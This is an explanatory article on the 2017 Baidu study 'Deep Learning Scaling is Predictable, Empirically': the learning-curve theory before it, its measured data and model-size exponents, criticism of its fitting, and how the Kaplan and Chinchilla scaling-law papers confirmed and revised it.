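# Hestness et al. (2017), "Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically", as an early scaling forecast

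## What was known about learning curves before December 2017

In December 2017, nine researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, a study of how the accuracy of neural networks depends on the amount of data they learn from. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numbers, called its parameters. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, and found that in all four, error fell along the same kind of curve as the amount of data grew. A little over two years later, researchers at OpenAI published similar curves for language models, which became widely known as scaling laws. People have since used such curves to argue about when advanced AI will arrive.

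In the Baidu study, Hestness and colleagues wanted to know how much better a model would get with more data. They saw three ways to improve a system: a better network design, a larger training set, or more computation. They complained that better designs "often depend on unreliable epiphany". A company can buy data and computation, so anyone who could predict their effect could work out the cost of an improvement before paying for it.

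### The vocabulary

Generalization error is a trained model's error on examples it was not trained on. A speech recognizer that has memorized its training recordings but gets every new one wrong has a low training error and a high generalization error. A learning curve plots generalization error against the size of the training set. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review, defines the curve more strictly as an average over all possible training sets of each size, because a single lucky sample can mislead. Many practitioners also use "learning curve" for a plot of error over the course of one training run, which the review calls a training curve.

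A power law is a relation of the form

error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number, the data exponent. With logarithmic scales on both axes the curve becomes a straight line, and β is its slope. At an exponent of -0.5, four times the data halves the error, and a hundred times the data cuts it to a tenth. At -0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times the data. A better α lowers the whole line, but the exponent decides whether further progress is affordable.

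Real learning curves eventually level off, because some recordings are unintelligible, some labels are wrong, and some outcomes are random. The error that remains however much data and computation one uses is called the irreducible error, γ, and adding it to the formula gives error = α × m^β + γ. On the logarithmic plot, the line flattens as it nears γ. Far above γ the line looks straight, so it gives a forecaster little hint of where the flattening will start.

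Error also needs a unit. For an image classifier, it can be the number of wrong answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the usual measure of its error is cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9, and certainty in the right word gives zero. The next word can't always be predicted with certainty, so the lowest achievable average loss is well above zero.

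### What theorists predicted

Learning theorists had been deriving the shape of learning curves for decades. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues start *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (1996) with the simplest derivation, in which a learner chooses from a finite list of N candidate rules, one of which is correct. A candidate with error rate ε makes no mistakes on m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Summing this probability over all the bad candidates and setting the total to δ, the accepted risk of failure, limits the error to about ln(N/δ)/m. This bound is a power law in the number of examples, with exponent −1. With a million candidates and a 1% risk, 1,000 examples guarantee an error of at most about 1.8%, and 2,000 examples guarantee half that.

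Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so theorists measured the size of a family of models by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d instead of counting its members. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error after training on m examples is at most d/m if the family contains the correct rule. If it does not, the error is at most √(d/m) above the lowest error the family can achieve. These bounds give the two exponents on m that recur in this literature, -1 and -0.5.

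These bounds hold for every possible source of data, so they are only upper limits on error, and often too loose to be useful. For a network with a VC dimension of a million and 100,000 training examples, √(d/m) is about 3.2, which guarantees only an error rate below 320%. Yet Haussler and colleagues pointed to networks for handwritten characters that sometimes generalized well from fewer examples than they had weights. A bound's exponent can also differ from that of a real learning curve. As Viering and Loog explain, the worst case behind a bound can be a different source of data at each training-set size, whereas a real learning curve follows one fixed problem and can fall much faster than the bound.

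Researchers who borrowed methods from statistical physics studied the average case instead. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, used an approximation from that field to classify learning curves by whether the training labels contain noise and what kind of machine is learning.

| Situation | Error after t examples, for large t | With four times the data |
|---|---|---|
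| Clean labels, a single correct setting of the parameters | proportional to 1/t | a quarter of the error |
| Clean labels, a whole region of correct settings | proportional to 1/t² | a sixteenth |
| Noisy labels, deterministic machine | proportional to 1/√t | half |
| Noisy labels, stochastic machine | a constant plus a term in 1/t | a quarter of the excess over the constant |

For cross-entropy loss, Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, found an irreducible floor plus an excess that shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of training examples. In the standard case the excess is the number of parameters divided by 2t, so a model with 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples has a loss 0.05 nats above the floor. Amari's companion result, in *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), covers two-class problems with clean labels,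 where the loss falls as the number of parameters divided by t, whatever the network's architecture. If that held in practice, a better architecture could lower the learning curve on a log-log plot but not change its slope. All these formulas describe the limit of very many examples, however, and deep networks often have more parameters than examples.

Hestness and colleagues added a small proof of their own in an appendix. In it, a learner estimates the probability that a fair coin lands heads as the fraction of heads in i flips. Its error is the distance between that fraction and one half. With two flips, two of the four equally likely sequences (both heads, both tails) give an error of 0.5 and the other two give zero, so the average error is 0.25. For any number of flips, the proof groups the sequences by their count of heads, weights each group by its size, and simplifies the sum with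 a standard approximation for factorials. The average error is about 1/√(2πi), or 0.04 after 100 flips and 0.02 after 400, which is a power law in the number of flips with exponent -0.5.

The coin example also shows why the literature contains more than one exponent. Scoring the same estimates by squared distance gives an average error of exactly 1/(4i), an exponent of -1, with no change to the learner. The exponent depends on both the problem and the error measure, so comparisons between studies have to account for both.

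Theorists also did not agree that the curve had to be one of these power laws. Haussler and colleagues cited calculations from physics in which the error drops suddenly at some sample size, and others with exponents that are neither -0.5 nor -1. In one old result, the error falls exponentially. When two classes are equally common and well separated, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example fails only if every example it has seen came from the wrong class, so its error after n examples is 2^−n. Theory therefore allowed several shapes, but its familiar exponents were much steeper than those the Baidu team later measured, which were mostly between -0.07 and -0.35.

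### What experimenters had measured

People had also been extrapolating learning curves for practical purposes since at least the early 1990s. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to identify which classifiers were worth training fully, since each full run was computationally demanding. Picking the best performer on a small sample is risky because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the classifier that is better at 10,000 examples is worse once the database exceeds 15,000. They therefore modeled test error as a floor plus a power law in the number of training examples, and training error as the same floor minus the same power law. The sum of the two errors is then twice the floor, and their difference is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

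Cortes and colleagues used three measurements on smaller training sets to predict the error of a modified LeNet, a network that reads handwritten digits, when trained on the full 60,000 digits. The predicted error was less than half that of the original network, which justified three weeks of training, and the measured result agreed well with the prediction. This was a complete forecast, with a fit, an extrapolation, a decision and a check, but it covered a single task and reached only a few times beyond the data. They also noticed that harder tasks, where error levels off at a higher value, had smaller exponents, meaning that error fell more slowly as data was added. They knew of no theory that explained this. Hestness and colleagues do not cite the work.

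Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used far more data. They were working on a grammar checker at Microsoft and wondered whether to invest in better algorithms or in more text. Their task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they needed no hand labeling and could train on a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem. They tested four simple learning methods on ten sets of confusable words. Average accuracy kept rising, in curves that looked "log-linear even out to one billion words", meaning roughly equal gains for each tenfold increase in text. The learned models also grew in size as the training text increased.

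As the training data grew from a million to a billion words, the error rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% on "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% on "among" and "between". Those are reductions by factors of about three and two, whereas an exponent of -0.5 would have reduced both error rates by a factor of about 32.

Baidu's speech group had already measured how error changes with the amount of training data. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a speech recognizer for English and Mandarin. In one experiment, the group trained a network with a fixed size of 68 million parameters on random fractions of 12,000 hours of English speech and measured its word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong. Gregory Diamos worked on both this project and the 2017 study.

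| Hours of speech | Word error rate, regular speech (%) | Word error rate, noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Amodei and colleagues called this a power law in which each tenfold increase in data lowers the error by about 40%. The numbers fit that description only loosely, since on regular speech the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53% and the next by 39%. Either a fixed network running short of capacity or an approaching floor on the error could produce this flattening. Capacity probably played some part, since in a separate comparison *Deep Speech 2* reports error falling steadily as networks grew from 18 million to 100 million parameters. Because the data experiment kept the network's size fixed, it can't show how much of the flattening comes from the data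 and how much from the model.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) published *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* five months before the Baidu study appeared. They trained image-recognition networks on an internal Google collection of 300 million pictures with 375 million machine-generated labels, about a fifth of which were wrong. Just four passes through the collection took about two months on 50 graphics processors. They then adapted the networks to standard tasks, such as finding objects in photographs, and compared the full collection with subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. They concluded that performance rises "logarithmically" with the amount of data. Larger networks gained more. On one object-detection benchmark, the full collection raised the score of a 152-layer network by 3 points and that of a 50-layer network by under 2.

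Sun and colleagues described precision as growing logarithmically with data. A logarithm adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in data, so it would eventually push precision past 100%. Viering and Loog doubt the claim for that reason, and Hestness and colleagues call it curious. Over a thirtyfold range of data, a logarithm and a shallow power law can look much alike, so the measurements may be sound even if the curve is not logarithmic. The difference matters for extrapolation because the two formulas give different predictions outside the measured range. Sun and colleagues also measured something slightly different from an ordinary learning curve, since they varied the amount of pretraining data and then scored the network on another task.

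Some of the evidence from this period was never written down as a curve. Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, joined Baidu in late 2014 and remembers seeing speech models improve as he gave them more data, more layers and longer training. He recalled this about ten years later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where he also said, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days". In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he recalled "very consistent patterns" and said he had at first assumed they were peculiar to speech. *Deep Speech 2* supports what he says about data and model size, but its tables cannot confirm how much he inferred from them at the time.

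His assumption about speech was reasonable, because nobody had applied the same procedure to several fields. Banko and Brill tracked accuracy with simple classifiers, the speech team tracked word errors at one network size, and the Google team tracked precision on a transfer task. Comparing slopes across these studies could therefore teach researchers little. They lacked a single method that resized the network to suit each amount of data and that a team could apply unchanged to text, images and sound.

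## The 2017 experiment and its results

Hestness and colleagues developed such a method and used about 50 years of GPU time to apply it. Their longest single training runs took six weeks.

### The procedure

For each field, the team took a network design that had recently achieved the best published accuracy on a large data set and reproduced that result. They then shuffled the training data and cut it into subsets that roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the whole, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. Without the shuffling, a small speech subset might contain only a few speakers, and the curve would reflect changes in the kind of data as well as the amount.

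They also removed most regularization, which limits how much a network memorizes its training examples. Weight decay, for instance, penalizes large parameter values. Regularization can make a network behave like a smaller one, and the team wanted to know how many parameters each amount of data required. The translation models kept dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but runs without it gave similar exponents.

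On the smallest subset, Hestness et al. trained many reduced versions of the network, with fewer or narrower layers, and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set, which shared no examples with the subsets. For the next subset, they enlarged that version in proportion to the data or somewhat less, then trained new versions of about that size. They repeated this process up to the largest subset. In most cases they also varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples the network processes per step).

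The composite learning curve plots the lowest error at each subset size on logarithmic axes, and the slope of a line through it is the data exponent. A second line, parameters = σ × m^β_p, relates the parameter counts of the models with those lowest errors to the subset size m, and its slope is the model-size exponent.

The team usually selected the best model and measured its error on the same validation set, which is a weakness of the design. The best of many candidates scores well partly by chance, so the reported errors are probably a little too low. For translation, the team avoided this by selecting models on one test set and scoring them on others.

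### The exponents

The translation data consisted of 4.5 million German sentences with English translations. The word-level language models trained on up to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset, a standard collection of English text, and the character-level models trained on up to 4%. The image classifiers sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and the speech recognizers trained on 11,940 hours of English speech.

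| Task | Error measure | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | share of word pieces wrong | -0.128 | 225 times | not given |
| Word language models | cross-entropy loss | about -0.066 | 36,000 times | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Character language models | cross-entropy loss | about -0.094 | 1,600 times | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Images | first guess wrong (top-1) | -0.309 | 9 times | 0.57 |
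| Images | all five best guesses wrong (top-5) | -0.488 | 4 times | |
| Images | cross-entropy loss | -0.35 | 7 times | |
| Speech | share of characters wrong | about -0.299 | 10 times | not given |

The fourth column follows from the third, since halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times the data. For an image model, that means nine times the photographs, which a team might plausibly collect, while a word model needs 36,000 times the text. The 36,000 figure illustrates the slope and should not be read as a forecast. The word models' training sets spanned a factor of 400, over which the fitted loss falls by only about a third, so a halving lies far outside the measured range. It may also be impossible, since the loss has a floor well above zero.

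The exponent for word models is also less certain than it looks. Hestness and colleagues give -0.0656, plus or minus 1%, for two network designs in the main text, but an appendix table lists -0.070 for one of them. Because the slope is so shallow, this difference reduces the data needed to halve the error from about 39,000 times as much to about 20,000 times as much.

The three image rows come from the same networks and the same photographs, so the spread from -0.309 to -0.488 is due to the error measure alone. The top-5 exponent of -0.488 is close to the -0.5 predicted by theory and outside the range of -0.07 to -0.35 that the paper gives as its main result. The team left it out of the summary table and noted that top-5 error is not a true measure of distance. The choice of error measure doesn't fully explain the gap between images and text, because on cross-entropy loss, which both fields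 report, the exponents are -0.35 for images and about -0.066 for text.

The model-size exponents are all below 1, so the best network grows more slowly than its training set. With ten times the data, the best word model has about five times as many parameters, and the best image classifier has just under four times as many. Using results that Banko and Brill published in 2001, Hestness and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.72 for two much simpler learning methods, which is close to their own figures for text.

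For speech, Hestness et al. tested too few model sizes to fit an exponent, but they did report where small networks stopped improving with more data. A recognizer with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Having 3.5 times the parameters let the larger model use about five times the data, which implies that the model size needed grows as the amount of data to the power of about 0.78, though two points are weak evidence.

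### Fixed-size curves and composite curves

The team began with translation models of fixed size, to match the theorists' assumptions as closely as possible. A power law plus a constant fitted the models' learning curves with a typical deviation under 0.6%. The exponents were -0.360 for a network with 17 million parameters and -0.300 for one with 48 million. The constant in each fit is the error of a network that has run out of capacity. This constant is lower for bigger networks, so it differs from the irreducible error, which no network can get below.

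A composite curve switches to a larger network before the smaller one levels off, so it stays straight for longer. For translation, its exponent was only -0.128, a shallower slope than for networks of fixed size. This is because the fixed-size exponents describe only the part of the error above the constant, whereas the composite exponent describes all of it.

As an invented example, suppose a fixed-size model gets 50% of words wrong, and 30 of those percentage points are a constant that more data doesn't reduce. At an exponent of -0.36, four times the data shrinks the other 20 points to about 12, for a total of 42%. A plain power law through 50% and 42% would have an exponent of about -0.12, so leaving out the constant makes the slope look much flatter. A similar effect may flatten the language models' slopes, because their loss has a floor that the team's straight-line fits leave out.

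### Three regions

From these results, Hestness and colleagues sketched a general learning curve with three parts. In the small data region, the model has too little data to do better than guessing. Their image classifiers were in this region below about 25 photographs per category. Their first guesses were wrong 99.9% of the time, the same rate as random guessing among 1,000 categories, and their loss was at least 6.9 nats. The curve then enters the power-law region, where each new example helps, and finally the irreducible error region, where it flattens out.

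The team measured the small data region for images and the power-law region in all four fields, but they observed irreducible error only in toy problems, never in a real application. The right-hand end of the sketch is therefore a reasonable expectation. They suggested using the human error rate as a rough guide to the irreducible error. If people do better than the model on the same data, the model should have room to improve.

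The image classifiers trained on 1 to 800 photographs per category, but the small data region extends to around 25, where the power law starts. The power law therefore covers a factor of about 32 in dataset size, or five doublings.

### Better designs shift the line

In its announcement, which ETF Trends republished, Baidu said the most surprising result was that different network designs and training methods had the same exponent within a field. A better design moved the whole line down without changing its slope.

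The best evidence comes from word language models, where the team compared long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which take in text one word at a time and carry a memory between words, with recurrent highway networks (RHNs), which do several layers of processing at each word. The two had nearly identical learning curves. Deepening the LSTM from two layers to four made it about 1.5% worse at every training set size but did not change the slope of its curve.

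For character models, Hestness et al. compared two methods of adjusting the parameters during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) scales every parameter's step by the same factor, while Adam adapts the step for each parameter. The exponents were similar, at -0.0936 with SGD and -0.0954 with Adam. Adam's loss was about 5% lower throughout, but its best models needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. Two quite different speech recognizers also had similar exponents, at -0.299 and -0.296.

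The comparisons are few for such a general claim, and all of them were between recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Translation and images had one design each, so those results can't test the claim. The team is more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract, writing that better designs "might not improve" the exponent and that they had "yet to find" anything that did. Later researchers tested the claim on a wider range of designs.

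Even if the claim is right, better designs still matter. Where the slope is shallow, a small downward shift in the curve is equivalent to a large increase in data. Adam's 5% improvement is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much text. For word models, a design that lowered the loss by 10% would be equivalent to about five times as much text, and the gain would persist at every size.

### How predictable the curves were

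Hestness and colleagues fitted their lines to results they already had. They describe no test in which they fitted a line to the smaller subsets and compared the error it implied for the largest subset with the measured error. Cortes and colleagues, by contrast, extrapolated the error of their digit reader before they had the result. Hestness and colleagues did project the model size from each subset to the next, but only to decide where to start searching. "Predictable" in the title therefore means that the results were regular. Viering and Loog recommend fitting a learning curve to some of its points and testing it on the rest, because a fitted curve can overfit like any other model.

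The runs that strayed from the line were the largest ones, which matter most for extrapolation. Word models began to drift above it at 10% of the Billion Word Dataset and character models at 2%. Translation models and one speech recognizer drifted too. The team attributed this to large networks being harder to train and to models running out of capacity, and they often ran out of GPU memory for the biggest models. When they raised the batch sizes and learning rates, they "usually closed a significant portion of the gap", and the retuned word models ended on the line or just above it. In its announcement on ETF Trends, the company was slightly more optimistic, writing that a search "often closes the gap".

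A good argument for retuning is that the curve is meant to show the lowest error achievable with each amount of data, and a badly tuned run gives only an upper limit on that error. More searching can bring the result closer to the lowest achievable error, and it can't make a model look better than it is, except slightly, through luck on the validation set.

The team used the line to help decide which results needed more tuning. They kept tuning when a point fell above it, but a point on the line looked finished, even though the same extra effort might have lowered it too. The line was therefore partly a target, and its slope depends to some extent on where the team spent its effort. A cleaner test would set both the line and the tuning budget before the large runs began.

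Viering and Loog object more broadly to judging power laws by eye. They point out that the Baidu team did not compare the power law with other formulas or analyze how well it fit, and needed heavy tuning to obtain it. They make similar remarks about later scaling studies, though they grant that those offer somewhat stronger evidence. They consider the power law no "more than a good candidate".

Over the 400-fold range of data used for the word models, a logarithm and a curve that levels off at about 40% of the starting loss can both stay within about 1.2% of the fitted power law. For the next doubling of data, the leveling curve gives a 3.5% fall in loss, the power law 4.5% and the logarithm 5.6%, which is close enough for many business decisions. The forecasts differ much more at a thousand times the data in the largest subset, where the loss is 52% of its starting value under the leveling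 curve, 43% under the power law and 29% under the logarithm.

The objection is not decisive, because the paper does give one measure of fit, the 0.6% for the fixed-size translation curves. Finding roughly straight lines in four unrelated fields is also better evidence than finding one. The other studies in Viering and Loog's review mostly favor power laws too. They report that a power law with a constant was the preferred formula across 30 machine translation settings, and the best for extrapolation in a study of decision trees and logistic regression. In another study of decision trees, however, an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in 13. It seems fair to accept the power law as a good description within the measured range, and to want a separate test before relying on it far outside that range.

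### Proposed uses and early reception

Debugging is the least demanding use of the curves. If error stops falling along the line as data grows, something may be wrong with the settings, the design or the data, and a false alarm leads only to some extra tuning. The team had treated the drift of its own language models from the line as this kind of warning.

They also proposed searching for new designs on small data sets, where training takes less compute, and scaling up only the best ones. This depends on the claim that different designs have learning curves with equal slopes, because such curves never cross and the best design on a small data set is then also the best on a large one. The curves of other kinds of learner often do cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees in which this happened on 15 of 36 data sets. Hestness and colleagues also warned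 that a badly initialized network can do no better than guessing even with enough data to be in the power-law region, so a good design may look worthless in a small test. They left open how large a small test has to be. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant wrote in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) that most research had still not explicitly examined whether scaling laws could speed up model development.

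Finally, the team proposed using the two exponents to plan hardware. Engineers can use them to estimate how much data and how large a model a target error requires, and so roughly how much computation. The team also suggested that chip designers could accept shortcuts such as low-precision arithmetic, which may reduce accuracy by up to 20%, because faster training on more data might easily make up for the loss.

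The computation needed to make up for a 20% higher error depends heavily on the field. If computation grows as parameters times examples, the team's exponents imply about 2.5 times the computation for images and about 110 times for word models. Three of the team, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, continued this work in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, a paper on how model size affects training time and accuracy.

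Early readers were mostly interested in what the curves meant for companies. Within weeks of publication, Jack Clark (2017) described the work in the AI research newsletter *Import AI* as the beginnings of a theory for deep learning. He thought the finding was useful but said it "still requires experimental validation", and he took it as a further sign that computing power would become as strategic as data.

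In March 2018 the blogger Adrian Colyer reviewed Hestness et al. (2017) on *The Morning Paper*. He called it "a really wonderful study" and recommended using its curves to estimate the return on collecting more data. He first wrote that more data puts a company on an exponential path of improvement, but corrected the sentence after a reader objected that a power law gives diminishing returns.

A blog post by Aidoc, a company that makes AI for hospitals, welcomed the idea of using a small sample to predict how much a larger one would help. But its author found it suspicious that the image curve stopped at 512 photographs per category when ImageNet has more. The memory limits may explain the cutoff. Still, the author was right to look at that end of the graph, because any flattening would appear there first.

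In a September 2018 conference talk, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, Hestness presented the curves as a way to predict the accuracy and training time of models on larger data sets. According to the talk's description, training time stays roughly constant as models grow because larger models need fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

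## How Kaplan and Chinchilla confirmed and revised the result

The Baidu study did not use its fitted lines to predict results in advance, and it could find the best model for each data set only by searching for it. Rosenfeld et al. (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, worked on both problems. They called the Baidu study the most relevant earlier work, but objected that it offered no way to predict the error of a particular model and that its large-scale search required a prohibitive amount of computation.

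### One formula for data and model size

Rosenfeld and colleagues trained image classifiers on six data sets and language models on three. They halved the data and quartered the models again and again, and left the learning rate and other settings alone. With the model size fixed, error fell as a power law in the data until it reached a plateau that depended on the model. With the data fixed, it fell as a power law in the number of parameters, to a plateau that depended on the data. A simple formula with both properties is

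error = a/D^α + b/N^β + c

where D is the amount of data, N is the number of parameters and c is the irreducible error. A further function flattens the curve at the level of random guessing when the model or the data set is tiny, so one equation covers all three regions that the Baidu team had sketched.

They then tested the formula on runs they had not used to fit it. For ImageNet, they fitted it only to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count, trained on at most an eighth of the images, and predicted the error for all larger combinations of model and dataset size. The predictions were off by 4.5% on average, and by 0.5% in a similar test on Wikipedia text. The scale was small, though, as the largest language model had 41 million parameters and the largest text dataset had 100 million words.

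Their discussion also contains a derivation that later became important. Computation grows roughly as N × D. When N and D are chosen to reach a given error with the least computation, the data term and the model term stay in a fixed proportion, so D^α grows in proportion to N^β. The two exponents therefore determine how to split a larger compute budget between N and D.

### Computation as a third variable

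Four months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published an OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose terminology the field adopted. They used Transformers, networks that process all the words of a passage in parallel and learn which earlier words matter for predicting the next one. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found three power laws, one for each factor that can limit a model's performance.

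| What limits the model | Exponent of the loss | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | -0.076 | 9,100 times |
| Data | -0.095 | 1,500 times |
| Computation, well spent | -0.050 | a million times |

The values in the last column are calculated from the exponents and, as with Baidu's word models, lie far outside the measured range. Kaplan and colleagues confirmed the 2017 result for data on a new architecture. Loss again followed a shallow straight line when plotted against the amount of data on logarithmic axes. The Baidu team chose a new network size for each amount of data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used a single network of about 700 million parameters and ended each run when its test loss stopped falling.

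The law for computation was new. It came with a rule for dividing computation between model size and data, in which the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is the training computation. With ten times the computation, one should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text, and stop while the loss is still about 10% above its converged value. Kaplan et al. wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

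Kaplan and his colleagues left an irreducible term out of their formulas because they saw no sign of the loss flattening, though they knew it must level off somewhere. They also noticed that their laws could not all hold forever, because if data grows as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from computation eventually falls below the loss predicted from data. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second), with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. They considered this "many orders of magnitude away". Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, took about 6,700 petaflop/s-days to train, or about two-thirds of the computation in their estimate.

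### Chinchilla's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked again how to split a fixed budget. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 Transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of computation.
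- They fixed nine budgets, varied the model size within each, and located the bottom of the resulting valley in the loss.
- They fitted a formula to all the final losses: loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The formula has the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had used, without the random-guessing part. The three methods estimated that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, so parameters and data should grow about equally, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

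By this rule Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, was four times too large. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. This was an expensive test of a real forecast, though only at one point. The fitted formula predicts the loss quite precisely, giving 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of under 3%, but it doesn't predict exam scores. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the score rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Competitive human forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023.

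Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error in OpenAI's recipe on the learning-rate schedule. Training works best when the learning rate falls to a low value just as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and measured losses partway through it. Those losses are higher than they would have been in runs planned to end at those points, so training on less data looked worse than it was, which distorted the recommended split between model size and data. Most of the OpenAI models were also small, and the best model size departs from a straight line as compute budgets grow.

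*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap between the two results to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding table, which turns words into numbers and makes up a large share of a small model. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then removed the discrepancy by correcting the compute count for the last layer, the warmup period and the tuning of small models. They found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential, which suggests that the Chinchilla paper's explanation of the earlier error was probably wrong, although its scaling rule held up.

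In mid-2026 an article on Chinese social media claimed that a "bug" in the OpenAI paper had misled the industry for two years. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) tries to correct that story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Companies that will run a model many times now deliberately train smaller models on far more data, because small models are cheaper to use.

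### Three answers to how data should grow

Kaplan and colleagues described the 2017 study and a 2019 follow-up as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". But they found that data could grow more slowly than model size, whereas the Baidu team had found that it must grow faster. Hoffmann and colleagues cited neither Hestness nor Rosenfeld, so they did not address the disagreement.

In the Baidu study's word models, parameters grew as D^0.69, so data grows as N^1.45. OpenAI's rule for avoiding overfitting has data growing as N^0.74. The rules are easier to compare when parameters are expressed in terms of computation, a conversion that none of the papers makes. If computation is proportional to parameters times data, Baidu's rule implies that computation grows as N^2.45, so parameters grow as C^0.41. The first two entries in the last column below come from this arithmetic, and the other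 two come from the papers.

| Rule | Data for 10 times the parameters | Growth of parameters with computation |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu: best word model for each data set | 28 times | C^0.41 |
| Kaplan: enough data to avoid overfitting | 5.5 times | C^0.57 |
| Kaplan: best use of computation | 2.3 times | C^0.73 |
| Chinchilla: best use of computation | 10 times | C^0.50 |

On this scale, OpenAI's overfitting rule is closest to Chinchilla's, followed by Baidu's rule and then OpenAI's recipe for allocating computation. But Baidu's team was solving a different problem, so it would be too generous to call its rule an early discovery of the right split. The team wanted the network that does best on a given data set, however much computation that takes. A best size existed because the team had removed most regularization, so an oversized network could do worse than a smaller one.

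Kaplan and colleagues used dropout and stopped each run before overfitting set in. Under those conditions they expected a larger model always to do better than a smaller one, so there was no best size to find. They instead calculated how much data would keep the penalty for limited data below about 0.02 nats, the size of the random variation between runs. A model with a billion parameters needed about 23 billion tokens. Baidu's and OpenAI's rules can both be right about their own experiments, because Baidu's describes the best model size for a given amount of data, while OpenAI's describes how much data a model needs to keep the penalty tolerably small.

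The conversion also assumes that every Baidu model made the same number of passes through its data. The result varies by field, from C^0.36 for images to C^0.48 for character models trained with Adam, but it is always below C^0.50 because all of Baidu's model-size exponents are below 1.

### A shallow line and a steep exponent

The slopes also appear to conflict. Baidu's data exponent for word models is about -0.066, while the exponent in the data term of Chinchilla's formula is 0.28 (-0.28 in the notation used so far). Taken at face value, the first means that halving the error takes 36,000 times the data, and the second means that it takes 12 times.

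The exponents differ mostly because Chinchilla's applies only to the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69, while Baidu's applies to the whole loss. For a very large model, Chinchilla's formula reduces to 1.69 + 410.7/D^0.28, which gives a loss of 2.93 at a billion tokens, 2.34 at ten billion and 2.03 at a hundred billion. A pure power law through the first and last of these points has a slope of -0.08. Over the range on which Hoffmann and colleagues trained, from 5 to 500 billion tokens, the slope is -0.057. Someone who left out the floor could therefore measure an exponent very close to Baidu's.

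However, the curve does flatten, from a slope of -0.098 over the first tenfold increase to -0.062 over the second, so the largest runs would drift above a straight line drawn through the smaller ones. A floor could therefore explain some of the drift that Baidu's language models still showed after retuning.

The example only shows that the two exponents are compatible in principle. Baidu's word models trained on roughly 1 to 400 million words. Chinchilla's formula gives a slope of about -0.19 for datasets of that size, but they are far smaller than those used to fit it. The two studies also used different architectures, vocabularies and texts.

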